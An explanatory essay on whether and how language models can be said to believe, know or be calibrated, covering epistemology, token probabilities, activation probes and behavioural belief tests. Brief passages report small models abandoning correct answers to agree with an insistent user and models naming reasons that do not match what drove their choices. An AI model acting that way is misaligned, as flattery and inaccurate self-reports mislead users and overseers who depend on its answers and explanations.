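# Defining and testing belief, knowledge, justification and calibration in language models

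## What the words mean and what a language model computes

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Engineers have built chatbots and software agents on this ability. People who use and study these programs describe them in words for human thought, saying that a model "knows" a fact, "believes" a claim, or is "confident" or "well calibrated". Philosophers in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, have long argued over what such words mean for people. More recently, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether the words also fit language models, and what a measurement would have to show to establish that they do.

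### One right answer

If a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, it knows the capital in a loose sense of "know" that requires only a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives a similar example, in which someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may want only the number who answer "Vienna". Most philosophers think "know" also has a stricter sense, and a single right answer isn't enough to show that the model knows the capital in that sense.

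*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) includes a reply from a very small model that begins by correctly naming Canberra as Australia's capital, then describes it as the country's largest city, on the northern coast, with more than three million people. Canberra is inland in the south-east and has about half a million people, and Sydney is the largest city. A grader who looked only at the reply's first sentence would have given it full marks. A leading model of 2026 is unlikely to make these mistakes.

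One right answer also doesn't show that the model would answer correctly if the question were reworded. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes a clumsier version with Hamburg. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how common such changes are across 13 models. They checked that each rewording asked for the same information, and they switched off the randomness in the models' output. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wordings and 38.4% when they took the most common grade across all wordings of each question. The scores are nearly identical because gains and losses cancelled out. For 14% of the questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the most common one,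 and in 30% of the sets of rewordings the model earned more than one grade out of "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Larger models were more consistent, but their grades still sometimes changed with the wording.

When a model answers at least one wording of a question correctly, Faghih and colleagues infer that it has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it reliably. That may often be true, but a model that gets several attempts also has several chances to guess correctly.

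A model's answer alone also does not show how confident the model is. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user contradicted the model and insisted on a particular wrong answer for up to four turns. Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, a small model from Meta, adopted the wrong answer on 300 of 313 questions. Qwen 3.5 9B, a somewhat larger model from Alibaba, did so on 159 of 287. In a follow-up on 46 of the Llama model's failures, it still answered correctly 16 times with the argument left in the conversation and 42 times when a neutral exchange replaced the argument. These answers alone do not show whether the pressure lowered the model's confidence in the fact or only made agreement a more likely reply.

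*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment with prompts that state a false capital, for instance that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital. A model can answer "Warsaw" from its training or "London" from the prompt. In the Canberra case both sources give the same word, so a reader cannot tell from the output which one the model used.

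These gaps matter in practice. A lie is, roughly, a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so testing a model for lying requires some way of establishing what it believes. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, therefore kept only cases in which the model knew the true answer under harmless instructions. If its standard for "knew" is too lax, some of the lies it collected are ordinary mistakes. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) draws a related difficulty from the writings of engineers who train models to be honest. A model could state sensible percentages by imitating a careful expert, without reporting any confidence of its own. And anyone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know whether rewording the question would have changed it.

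### Proposition, belief, credence, justification, knowledge

A *proposition* is the claim a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" express the same proposition, and a German translation would express it too.

A *belief* is the state of taking a proposition to be true, whether or not it is. Someone who believes a proposition normally does more than repeat it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) therefore includes questions that require a model to use a planted falsehood. For example, after a prompt that places Canada's capital in the Himalayas, the model has to estimate the capital's elevation.

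A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person can have a high credence in a proposition without believing it outright, because outright belief is closer to being sure. For example, someone may have a credence of 0.8 that the favourite will win an election and still not believe it outright.

*Justification* is whatever makes a belief well founded, such as good evidence or a reliable way of forming it. *Knowledge* here means knowing that something is the case, not knowing a person or knowing how to swim. Knowledge requires truth, so nobody knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia, however many people believe it.

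Philosophers have tried to build knowledge out of the other notions. The best-known attempt, the justified-true-belief analysis, sets three conditions for knowing a proposition, each of them necessary and all three together sufficient:

1. the proposition is true,
2. the person believes it, and
3. the person's belief in it is justified.

The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. If William flips a coin and firmly believes, for no reason, that it will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he did not know that it would land tails.

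*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that the three conditions together are not enough for knowledge. Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who validly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief, and accepts it for that reason, is also justified in believing the conclusion.

Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces, and believes, that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and by chance he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and, by Gettier's assumptions, justified.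 Yet it isn't knowledge, because he inferred it from the coins in Jones's pocket, while the coins that make it true are his own.

Most epistemologists accept the verdict. Many have proposed repairs to the definition, such as requiring that a reliable process produced the belief or that the belief could not easily have been false. Others have proposed quite different definitions of knowledge. None of these proposals has won general acceptance.

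Philosophers also disagree about what justifies a belief. *Internalists* hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is internal to the believer, which they usually take to be the believer's mental states or what the believer can find by reflection. Two thinkers who are internally identical would therefore have justification for the same beliefs (*Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Externalists* hold that outside factors can also matter, such as how often the process that produced the belief produces true beliefs. On some externalist views, a believer can be justified without being able to give any reason for the belief.

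### From tokens to text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. In symbols, the model computes P(next token | all the tokens so far).

A language model computes with a neural network, which consists of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. The network first turns each input token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then revises these lists based on the surrounding tokens, and the last layer converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed between the input and the output are the model's *internal activations*. They change with the input, unlike the network's *parameters*, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards.

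To produce text, a program picks one token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, a step called *sampling*. It then appends the token to the input and runs the model again. In Keeling and Street's example, the input is the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The first draw may yield "David", and the next may yield "Fincher". Because sampling is random, the same question can receive different answers.

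Training has two stages. In *pretraining*, the model receives an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a *base model*, which is good at continuing documents but poor at following instructions. In *post-training*, developers train it further on examples of good replies and then with rewards, often derived from human judgements of which replies are better. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against concluding from pretraining that a model only predicts tokens, because post-training has other aims and because a learning objective does not describe what the system has learned.

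### The probability of a sentence and belief in what it says

Since a language model computes probabilities, one might hope to read its credences straight off them. The trouble is that they are probabilities of strings of words. To get the probability of a whole sentence, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

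Each extra token multiplies the probability of a sequence by a number that is almost always below 1. A sequence of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of about 0.000014, whether it is true or false.

Wording affects a sentence's probability as much as length does. A good model of English gives "It is in Canberra that Australia has its capital" a low probability because hardly anyone writes it that way, even though it is true. It may well give a higher probability to the false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is short, plainly worded and a common mistake. Probability also depends on how often people express a thought. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that a model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", because people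 write about some man or other more often than about someone named Cordelia, so the lower probability is no reason to think the model doubts that Cordelia went.

Degrees of belief follow different rules. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) gives these rules for sentences of formal logic, where μ(A) is the degree of belief that A is true. First, if logic alone guarantees A, then μ(A) = 1. Second, if logic rules out that A and B are both true, then μ(A or B) = μ(A) + μ(B). Together, these rules imply that logically equivalent sentences get the same degree of belief. If A and B are equivalent, then A and not-B exclude each other and one of them must be true, so μ(A) + μ(not-B) = 1. For the same reason, μ(B) + μ(not-B) = 1, so μ(A) = μ(B). String probabilities violate both the first rule and this consequence. "Either it is raining or it is not raining" is certain to be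 true but is an improbable string, and two wordings of one proposition nearly always get different probabilities.

The same difficulty affects short answers. A model asked for Australia's capital might give a probability of 0.55 to "Canberra" as the first word of its reply, 0.35 to "The" and 0.04 to "Sydney". The 0.55 is not its credence in Canberra, since most replies that start with "The" would also name Canberra. *Surface Form Competition*, by Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), gave this effect its name. Different expressions for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", divide a limited amount of probability among them, so a right answer can score lower than a wrong one.

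One remedy is to compare only rival answers in the same sentence, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney". Fierro and colleagues take this approach when they define a model's belief as high confidence in a proposition relative to the alternatives. This helps, but *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) identifies two distortions that remain. People tend not to mention what is obvious, so their text is a skewed sample of the facts. For example, writers seldom call a ripe banana yellow, and models trained on their text lean towards describing bananas as green. Post-training also distorts the probabilities. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model is rewarded for each correct prediction, its best policy is to answer "heads" every time, and so to give "heads" a probability near 1, even if it accurately represents the chance of heads as 0.7. Wagner and Abend conclude that it is sounder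 to have a model state its probability as part of its answer, although they grant that these stated probabilities are often poor.

### Reading internal activations with a probe

Besides a language model's output, researchers can study its activations. They usually do this with a *probe*, a small separate model that they train to read some piece of information from the activations.

To build a probe for truth, researchers assemble simple statements that they know to be true or false, often with negated versions. They run each statement through the language model and record the activations at one layer, commonly at the last token. Then they fit a simple classifier, a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off, to separate the true statements from the false. They test the classifier on statements that were not used to fit it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier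 of this type, which Bürger and colleagues built in 2024, sorted unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy from the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations carry information that correlates with truth in statements like those in the test. It does not show that the language model uses that information, which could be a by-product of other processing. Millière and Buckner explain that researchers have to intervene to find out whether it does. In work on grammar, researchers have erased the information about whether a subject is singular or plural from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. The corresponding experiment for truth is to alter the activations that a probe classifies as "true" and see whether the model's answers change.

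## Defining belief by what a model does

A probe requires access to a model's activations, but most people who talk about what a model believes have seen only its replies. People judge each other's beliefs on similar evidence, such as whether a friend says the shop is open and whether she sets out for it. Several philosophers hold that what a system does, and would do in other circumstances, determines what it believes rather than only providing evidence of its beliefs.

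### Interpretationism, superficialism and quasi-belief

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has the beliefs that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Lederman applied it to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). In their formulation, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The definition covers beliefs and desires together because neither predicts much alone. For example, someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the desires Goldstein and Lederman propose for a chatbot are to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus any goals that the prompt sets. If a chatbot with those desires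 believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it should name Canberra when asked for the capital, and it should also suggest a hotel there to someone who wants to visit the Australian parliament.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) sets a standard for "well enough". The hypothesis must be simpler than its rivals and stay accurate across many circumstances, including ones that never occur. The hypothesis that a person has beliefs meets this standard, but the same hypothesis about an apple does not. As the paper presents it, interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or any particular internal state.

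In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel (2025) classes interpretationism as a form of *superficialism*, the view that readily observed facts about an entity entirely determine whether it believes something. Deeper facts, such as how its brain or program works, matter only through their effects on the readily observed ones. He imagines an entity made of solid balsa wood that would always act just like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous. The entity is presumably physically impossible, but on a purely behavioural version of superficialism it would share the person's belief.

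Schwitzgebel's own version counts conscious experience as part of the surface, so that believing the dungarees to be hideous includes a disposition to feel revolted at the sight of them. He argues that this fits the reasons people have for caring about belief. Someone choosing a birthday present wants to know what would delight a friend and has no interest in her neural architecture. On this version, though, nobody can say whether a language model fully believes anything without first saying whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel therefore defines a substitute that leaves experience out, and marks it with an asterisk. A model has the asterisked belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia if, roughly,

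1. it consistently says so in reply to a direct question,
2. it often says so where the fact bears on something else it is writing,
3. it rarely denies the fact, or what obviously follows from it, or professes ignorance,
4. it commonly combines the fact with its other beliefs to draw obvious conclusions that matter to its output, and
5. these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence comes in against the fact.

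Schwitzgebel considers the vagueness of the conditions a merit because ordinary ascriptions of belief are also vague. In March 2025, he judged that models met them for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, named iron as the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, then listed the elements and correctly concluded that it was cobalt. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a model can still meet the conditions for some facts and not others. The small Llama model that Dutta and colleagues persuaded to abandon most of its correct answers fails the fifth condition for those facts, unless a user's insistence counts as evidence.

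In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) uses the term *quasi-belief* to set the dispute aside. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief" and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. An engineer can then ask whether a coding agent quasi-believes that it is working on a Windows machine, which would explain the commands it issues, without first settling whether the agent has beliefs.

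Even quasi-belief requires behaviour orderly enough to interpret. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) take seriously the worry that language models' behaviour is too disorganised to interpret, and they do not consider the behavioural evidence decisive. Chalmers replies that interpretation can start from a consistent core, and that a model may lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where its answers are unstable. The reply is reasonable, but the size of that core has to be determined empirically.

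### The objection that a model only predicts text

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that the word "belief" misleads people about language models, however orderly the models' behaviour is. According to Shanahan, a model given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" predicts which words are likely to come next, based on the statistics of human text, even though the user seems to be asking about the Moon. The task is the same when the right continuation is a fact about Frodo Baggins, or the words "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle", although the difference between history, fiction and a nursery rhyme matters to the reader.

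Shanahan argues that a model knows at most that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", and that it is a category mistake to equate this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, a model that knew "little" was likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. He concludes that the *bare model*, the network with its trained parameters, is not the kind of thing that can have beliefs. He thinks a whole chatbot, which includes the software around the network, is, but he denies that a simple chatbot has any beliefs, because it cannot check its words against the world.

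The usual reply, which builds on Millière and Buckner's warning about pretraining, is that a training objective does not determine how a system meets it. Pretraining rewards any mechanism that improves the predictions. Much of the text is about the world, so tracking the state of the world may be one of the better mechanisms. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but nobody concludes from this that people have beliefs only about reproduction.

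There is evidence that language models do more than pick a plausible next word. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which the model Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activation representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before Claude had started the new line, and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Claude still produced one token at a time, but it planned ahead. This undercuts the inference that a model that predicts the next token does nothing else, though planning a rhyme is very different from taking a proposition to be true.

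Shanahan anticipated this reply. He grants that training might produce unexpected mechanisms, but argues that none inside the bare model can be sensitive to truth, because the model has only words and nothing to measure them against. This is partly a prediction about what researchers will find in the activations, which probe studies can help test. It is also a claim about contact with the world, and systems have changed in that respect since he wrote. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects its mistake has something besides text statistics to measure its output against. Shanahan did not rule out that some system built on a language model could have beliefs, and his case against simple chatbots applies much less well to such an agent.

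Someone who accepts interpretationism can reject the demand that a model have special contact with the world, provided that attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour. The disagreement then depends on whether belief is just a pattern in behaviour, and no longer on facts about training.

### What holds the belief

Each of these accounts refers to "a system", but it is not obvious which system that is. A company may use one set of parameters to serve millions of people at once. If replies in one conversation fit the belief that a stock will rise and replies in another fit the belief that it will fall, it matters a great deal whether the same believer produced both.

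One candidate for what has the beliefs is the model itself, meaning the network with its fixed weights. Beckmann and Butlin report Chalmers's objections that the model is an abstract mathematical function, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. A particular piece of hardware does change, but it is no better a candidate, because successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in different states, and a single server typically handles many conversations at once.

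Because of these problems, many philosophers take the believer to be the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is real and persists even though computers around the world jointly maintain it. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a sequence of instances that take over the conversation from one another. If a service switches to a different model partway through a conversation, the believer survives on the thread view but is replaced by a new one on the virtual-instance view.

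The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these, arguing that successive steps of a conversation share little except the transcript. He thinks this is too weak a connection to make a lasting subject, so the user's sense of a continuing partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin answer that more than the transcript carries over. For each token it processes, a model stores intermediate results at every layer and uses them when computing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the computation for token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to earlier positions. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the stored plan to end on "rabbit", and might end on "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the virtual instance over the thread.

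The remaining candidate is the *persona*, a stable character with fairly coherent beliefs and values, of which the helpful assistant is the main example. Personas matter because one conversation can contain more than one. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave the open model Qwen 3 32B the kind of conversation that gradually leads a chatbot to describe itself as conscious. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored results for its earlier replies towards the assistant persona but left the transcript unchanged, and the model called itself a "language model" every time. On the persona view, the two sets of answers come from two believers, so it would be a mistake to look for one set of beliefs behind both.

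*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) also ascribes beliefs to the character, but locates the character in the exchange between user and model. This character can survive a change of hardware or model, much as successive men hold the title of Dread Pirate Roberts in the novel *The Princess Bride*. Its dispositions must carry over, including what it has picked up in the conversation so far.

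The choice of what to treat as the holder of a belief affects how to run a test and how to read the result. If the weights hold the belief, a tester should question the model in many fresh conversations, and conflicting answers are evidence that it lacks the belief. If the virtual instance holds it, the questions have to share a context, because two conversations may disagree, as two people may, without this counting against either instance having the belief. It is better to copy the conversation at some point and put a different question to each copy, since a model that is asked the questions one after another can read its earlier replies and keep to them. If the persona holds the belief, the tester also has to check that the same persona is active throughout and exclude answers that the model gave in another role.

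### Sixteen answers and one number

Under interpretationism, a model's belief about a question should predict what the model does in situations nobody has yet tried. Smolin and Wilder built a test of this for cases that depend on an unknown yes-or-no fact, with 500 cases in each of three domains.

- In kidney disease screening, the model received a profile of a patient from a US health survey, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
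- In Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves, the model received what one villager could see at some point in a game, and the unknown fact was whether a certain other player was a werewolf.
- In social science forecasting, the model received the materials of a survey experiment, and the unknown fact was whether the average outcome was higher under condition A than under condition B.

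For every case, each model answered 16 prompts. In the kidney cases they were as follows.

| Kind of prompt | Number | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability report | 3 | Give a number from 0 to 1, pick one of five ranges, or pick one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
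| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and otherwise loses 1 |
| Stated costs | 4 | Decide on screening when missing a case costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as screening a healthy patient |

The last three rows describe the same decisions in different terms. If p is the probability of disease, a bet on disease that wins 2 points or loses 1 has an expected gain of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/3. If a missed case is twice as bad as a needless screening, screening is the better choice on average when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which again means p is above 1/3.

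Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the answer to the unknown question is yes. Their formula uses the *logit* of a probability, which is the natural logarithm of the odds: logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For each yes-or-no decision, the probability that the model acts (by screening the patient, say, or taking the bet) is

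logit P(act | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β greater than 0.

The intercept α and the slope β can differ between prompts but are the same for all cases in a domain. The *monotonicity* restriction is that β is positive, so the probability of acting can only rise as z rises. For the prompt that asks for a number, the reports in the formula vary around an average of z, which ties the scale of z to ordinary probabilities. The 16 answers are independent given z, so any correlation between them must come from z.

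To run the test, Smolin and Wilder first estimated the intercepts, slopes and other fixed quantities for each model and domain, holding back a fifth of the cases. Next, they used only the three probability reports from a held-back case to infer which values of z were likely. Finally, they used those values to predict the 13 decisions. They also ran the test in the other direction, using the decisions to predict the reports.

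A second version of the formula builds in the threshold τ that the instructions imply, and uses a single α and β for all framings:

logit P(act | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Suppose a model's z for a patient is 0.6, the prompt implies a threshold of 1/3, α = 0 and β = 4. The odds are 1.5 for z and 0.5 for the threshold, so the logits differ by ln(1.5) − ln(0.5) = ln 3. Multiplying by β gives 4 ln 3 = ln 81, so the odds of acting are 81 to 1 and the probability of acting is 81/82, or about 0.99. For a patient with z = 0.4, just above the threshold, the probability of acting is about 0.76, and at z = 1/3 it is exactly one half. A larger slope β makes this probability change more sharply around the threshold, and if the slope is near zero, the belief hardly affects the decision.

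The test needs the restrictions on these curves because a formula that could connect z to the answers in any way could encode any behaviour in one number. A tester could write the model's 13 decisions as ones and zeros, set z to 0.1011001110100, and have the response function for each prompt return the corresponding digit. Every possible set of answers would then fit a belief, even if the model screened a patient at thresholds of 5% and 20% but refused at 10%. Predicting answers that were not used to infer z rules out the crudest version of this method. But a flexible enough function could still exploit a regular pattern unrelated to how likely the disease is, such as a tendency to choose option A. With monotonic curves, good predictions have to come from a quantity that, like a degree of belief, makes the model more likely to act as it increases.

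### What the test found

For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95. This index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. R², the share of the variation in answers that the predictions account for, was between 60 and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower on both measures. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and their scores broadly followed a general index of capability. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not detectably improve the predictions.

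Smolin and Wilder also ran harder tests of transfer. They estimated the second formula from two of the three framings, for instance thresholds and costs, and used it to predict choices in the third. They did the same with domains, and then changed framing and domain together. For the most capable models, the predicted ranking of cases stayed close to perfect, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. R² was lower when they inferred z from the probability reports alone and Werewolf was the new domain. The predictions lost much more accuracy for weaker models. The transfer results for the most capable models are the study's best evidence for a belief that is general in the way interpretationism requires, because the predictions used no examples of the new kind of question.

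The wording of a decision also affected weaker models, which often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt presented the choice as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model has something like a belief but does not reliably convert it into a number or apply a stated rule to it. Their evidence is that the weaker models' answers still rose and fell, if noisily, with one hidden quantity. For the best models, the answer to "how probable is it?" alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other answers together provided. This does not show whether the stated probabilities obey the laws of probability.

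To examine what holds the belief, Smolin and Wilder ran the copying procedure on two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, a model wrote five pieces of reasoning about the unknown fact, without having to give a number. They then started five new runs from each piece and asked for a probability in each run. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a follow-up with all 16 prompts, they could usually predict decisions made after one piece of reasoning from answers given after another, but predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the answers and decisions followed the same piece.

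Some of what predicts the answers comes from the weights, and some forms during the reasoning. A tester who averages over fresh conversations will miss what forms during the reasoning. But runs in the same branch share the same text, and part of their agreement may come from continuing in the direction of that text. The experiment also did not vary the persona.

The evidence is also limited because every case involves one yes-or-no fact and a single decision, whereas most of what people call belief shows in longer activity. The main analysis used only cases in which all 16 answers had a readable format, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt also told the model to reason before answering, so a model can estimate a probability in writing each time and compare it with the threshold. If it does, a high score shows that separate runs arrive at similar estimates and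 apply them properly. An interpretationist can accept that as belief, but it is weaker evidence for a standing belief that the model had before it began to write.

### Predictable choices and inaccurate explanations

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares models' choices with the reasons they give for them. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For the drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the goal was the best outcome for patients over five years. Neither option was better on every attribute. After choosing, the model named one attribute as the most important to its choice.

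Freedman and Toni used 400 problems per theme to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. Suppose a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1.0 for safety. Suppose also that drug A is one level better than the other drug on efficacy, one level worse on safety, and equal on the rest. The contributions are then +1.5 and −1.0. If the model has no general leaning towards either position, the logit of choosing A is 0.5, so the probability is about 0.62, and efficacy is the *driver* of the predicted choice.

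The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on 100 new problems per theme, across four model families and three themes. The attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches were near-ties. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of cases where the two largest contributions were close together, and in 11% where they were furthest apart. But the mismatches also mattered when Freedman and Toni deleted one attribute at a time from the descriptions in 314 cases of disagreement. Deleting the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, and deleting the named attribute changed it in 36.0%.

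They describe the result as a weak form of superficial belief, limited to the decision at hand. It is a mixed case on Schwitzgebel's conditions, because the choices are regular enough to suggest a belief that efficacy matters most for patients, but the model often doesn't say so when asked directly. Interpretationists also pair belief with desire, and the choices alone don't show which of the two explains a heavy weight on safety. It could reflect a belief that safety does most for patients over five years, or a preference for safe drugs whatever they do for patients. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by stating the payoffs in most of their prompts, which leaves less room for the model's own preferences.

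### Whether good prediction is enough

A kidney risk calculator might add up points for age, blood pressure and diabetes, convert the total into a probability and compare it with a threshold the user enters. It would do almost perfectly on Smolin and Wilder's kidney test, but few people would say that it believes anything about the patient, so a high score on a narrow test can't be sufficient for belief. An interpretationist can answer this objection, because Lederman and Mahowald's standard requires the belief hypothesis to be simpler than its rivals and to hold across many circumstances. The calculator's scoring formula is as simple as the belief hypothesis and predicts perfectly, and the calculator has no behaviour to explain outside its one task. Nobody has a comparably short formula for a large language model, and the same model can discuss the patient's diet, explain the test result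 and bet on the diagnosis.

Keeling and Street use a similar test, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They count mental states as real if ascribing them predicts behavior more efficiently than describing the system's physical parts or design. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, fails this test. Physics predicts everything the ball does, and two castaways who separately guessed at Wilson's thoughts would have no reason to agree. Two users who make the same guess about a chatbot's character, however, can check it by asking the chatbot a question.

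Keeling and Street's other comparison is with a character that passes only part of the test. In a game of Dungeons and Dragons, one can predict what Roberta's character, the Ruthless Queen, will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to the Queen. But Roberta's own beliefs and her wish to keep the game going predict it equally well, and her psychology also explains what happens when she steps out of character. There is therefore no need to ascribe a mind to the Queen. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different because there is no equivalent of Roberta behind it. Several models or servers may contribute to one conversation, and the underlying model has no unified psychology of its own. This argument is open to challenge because the persona research shows that one set of weights produces recurring characters by shared mechanisms. If those mechanisms turned out to have stable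 beliefs of their own, there would be no more need to ascribe a mind to the chatbot's character than to the Queen.

Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. This doubt makes little difference for some purposes, such as testing whether a model is lying, which requires knowing which answer is consistent with the model's other behaviour. A quasi-belief provides that. The doubt matters more to someone who agrees with Schwitzgebel that belief involves experience, or who thinks a belief has to be a state inside the system. Two models could give the same 16 answers about a patient, one by forming a single estimate and using it every time, the other through 16 separate habits that happen to agree. An interpretationist would say they have the same belief as long as they would also agree on every further question. A representationalist,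 who takes a belief to be an internal state that represents something as true and guides behaviour, would want to look inside both models before saying so.

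## Defining belief by what a model represents internally

Under *representationalism*, beliefs are internal states, so two models that give the same 16 answers about a patient can differ in what they believe. Only the model that forms a single estimate of the patient's risk has a state that could be its belief about that risk.

### The case for looking inside

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions set by each of the main philosophical theories of representation. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

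The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a representation must affect what the system does as well as carry information. A successful probe does not establish that effect. Othello-GPT's activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and used them to reconstruct the board. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations for a square. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so the model was using the information.

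Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that language models have beliefs, because a belief must also guide behaviour stably. In the 2026 version of their paper, they call the instability of models' replies potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the beliefs may be stable while the replies vary, because the model says whatever will please the user. It is hard to tell from replies alone whether a model's belief has changed or only what it reports, which is a reason to examine the activations.

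*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a further reason to define a model's beliefs by its internal representations. Economists can find out which of two propositions a person thinks more likely by letting her choose between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. Her choice is informative because she wants the dollar. A model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read and alter every activation in a model, and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

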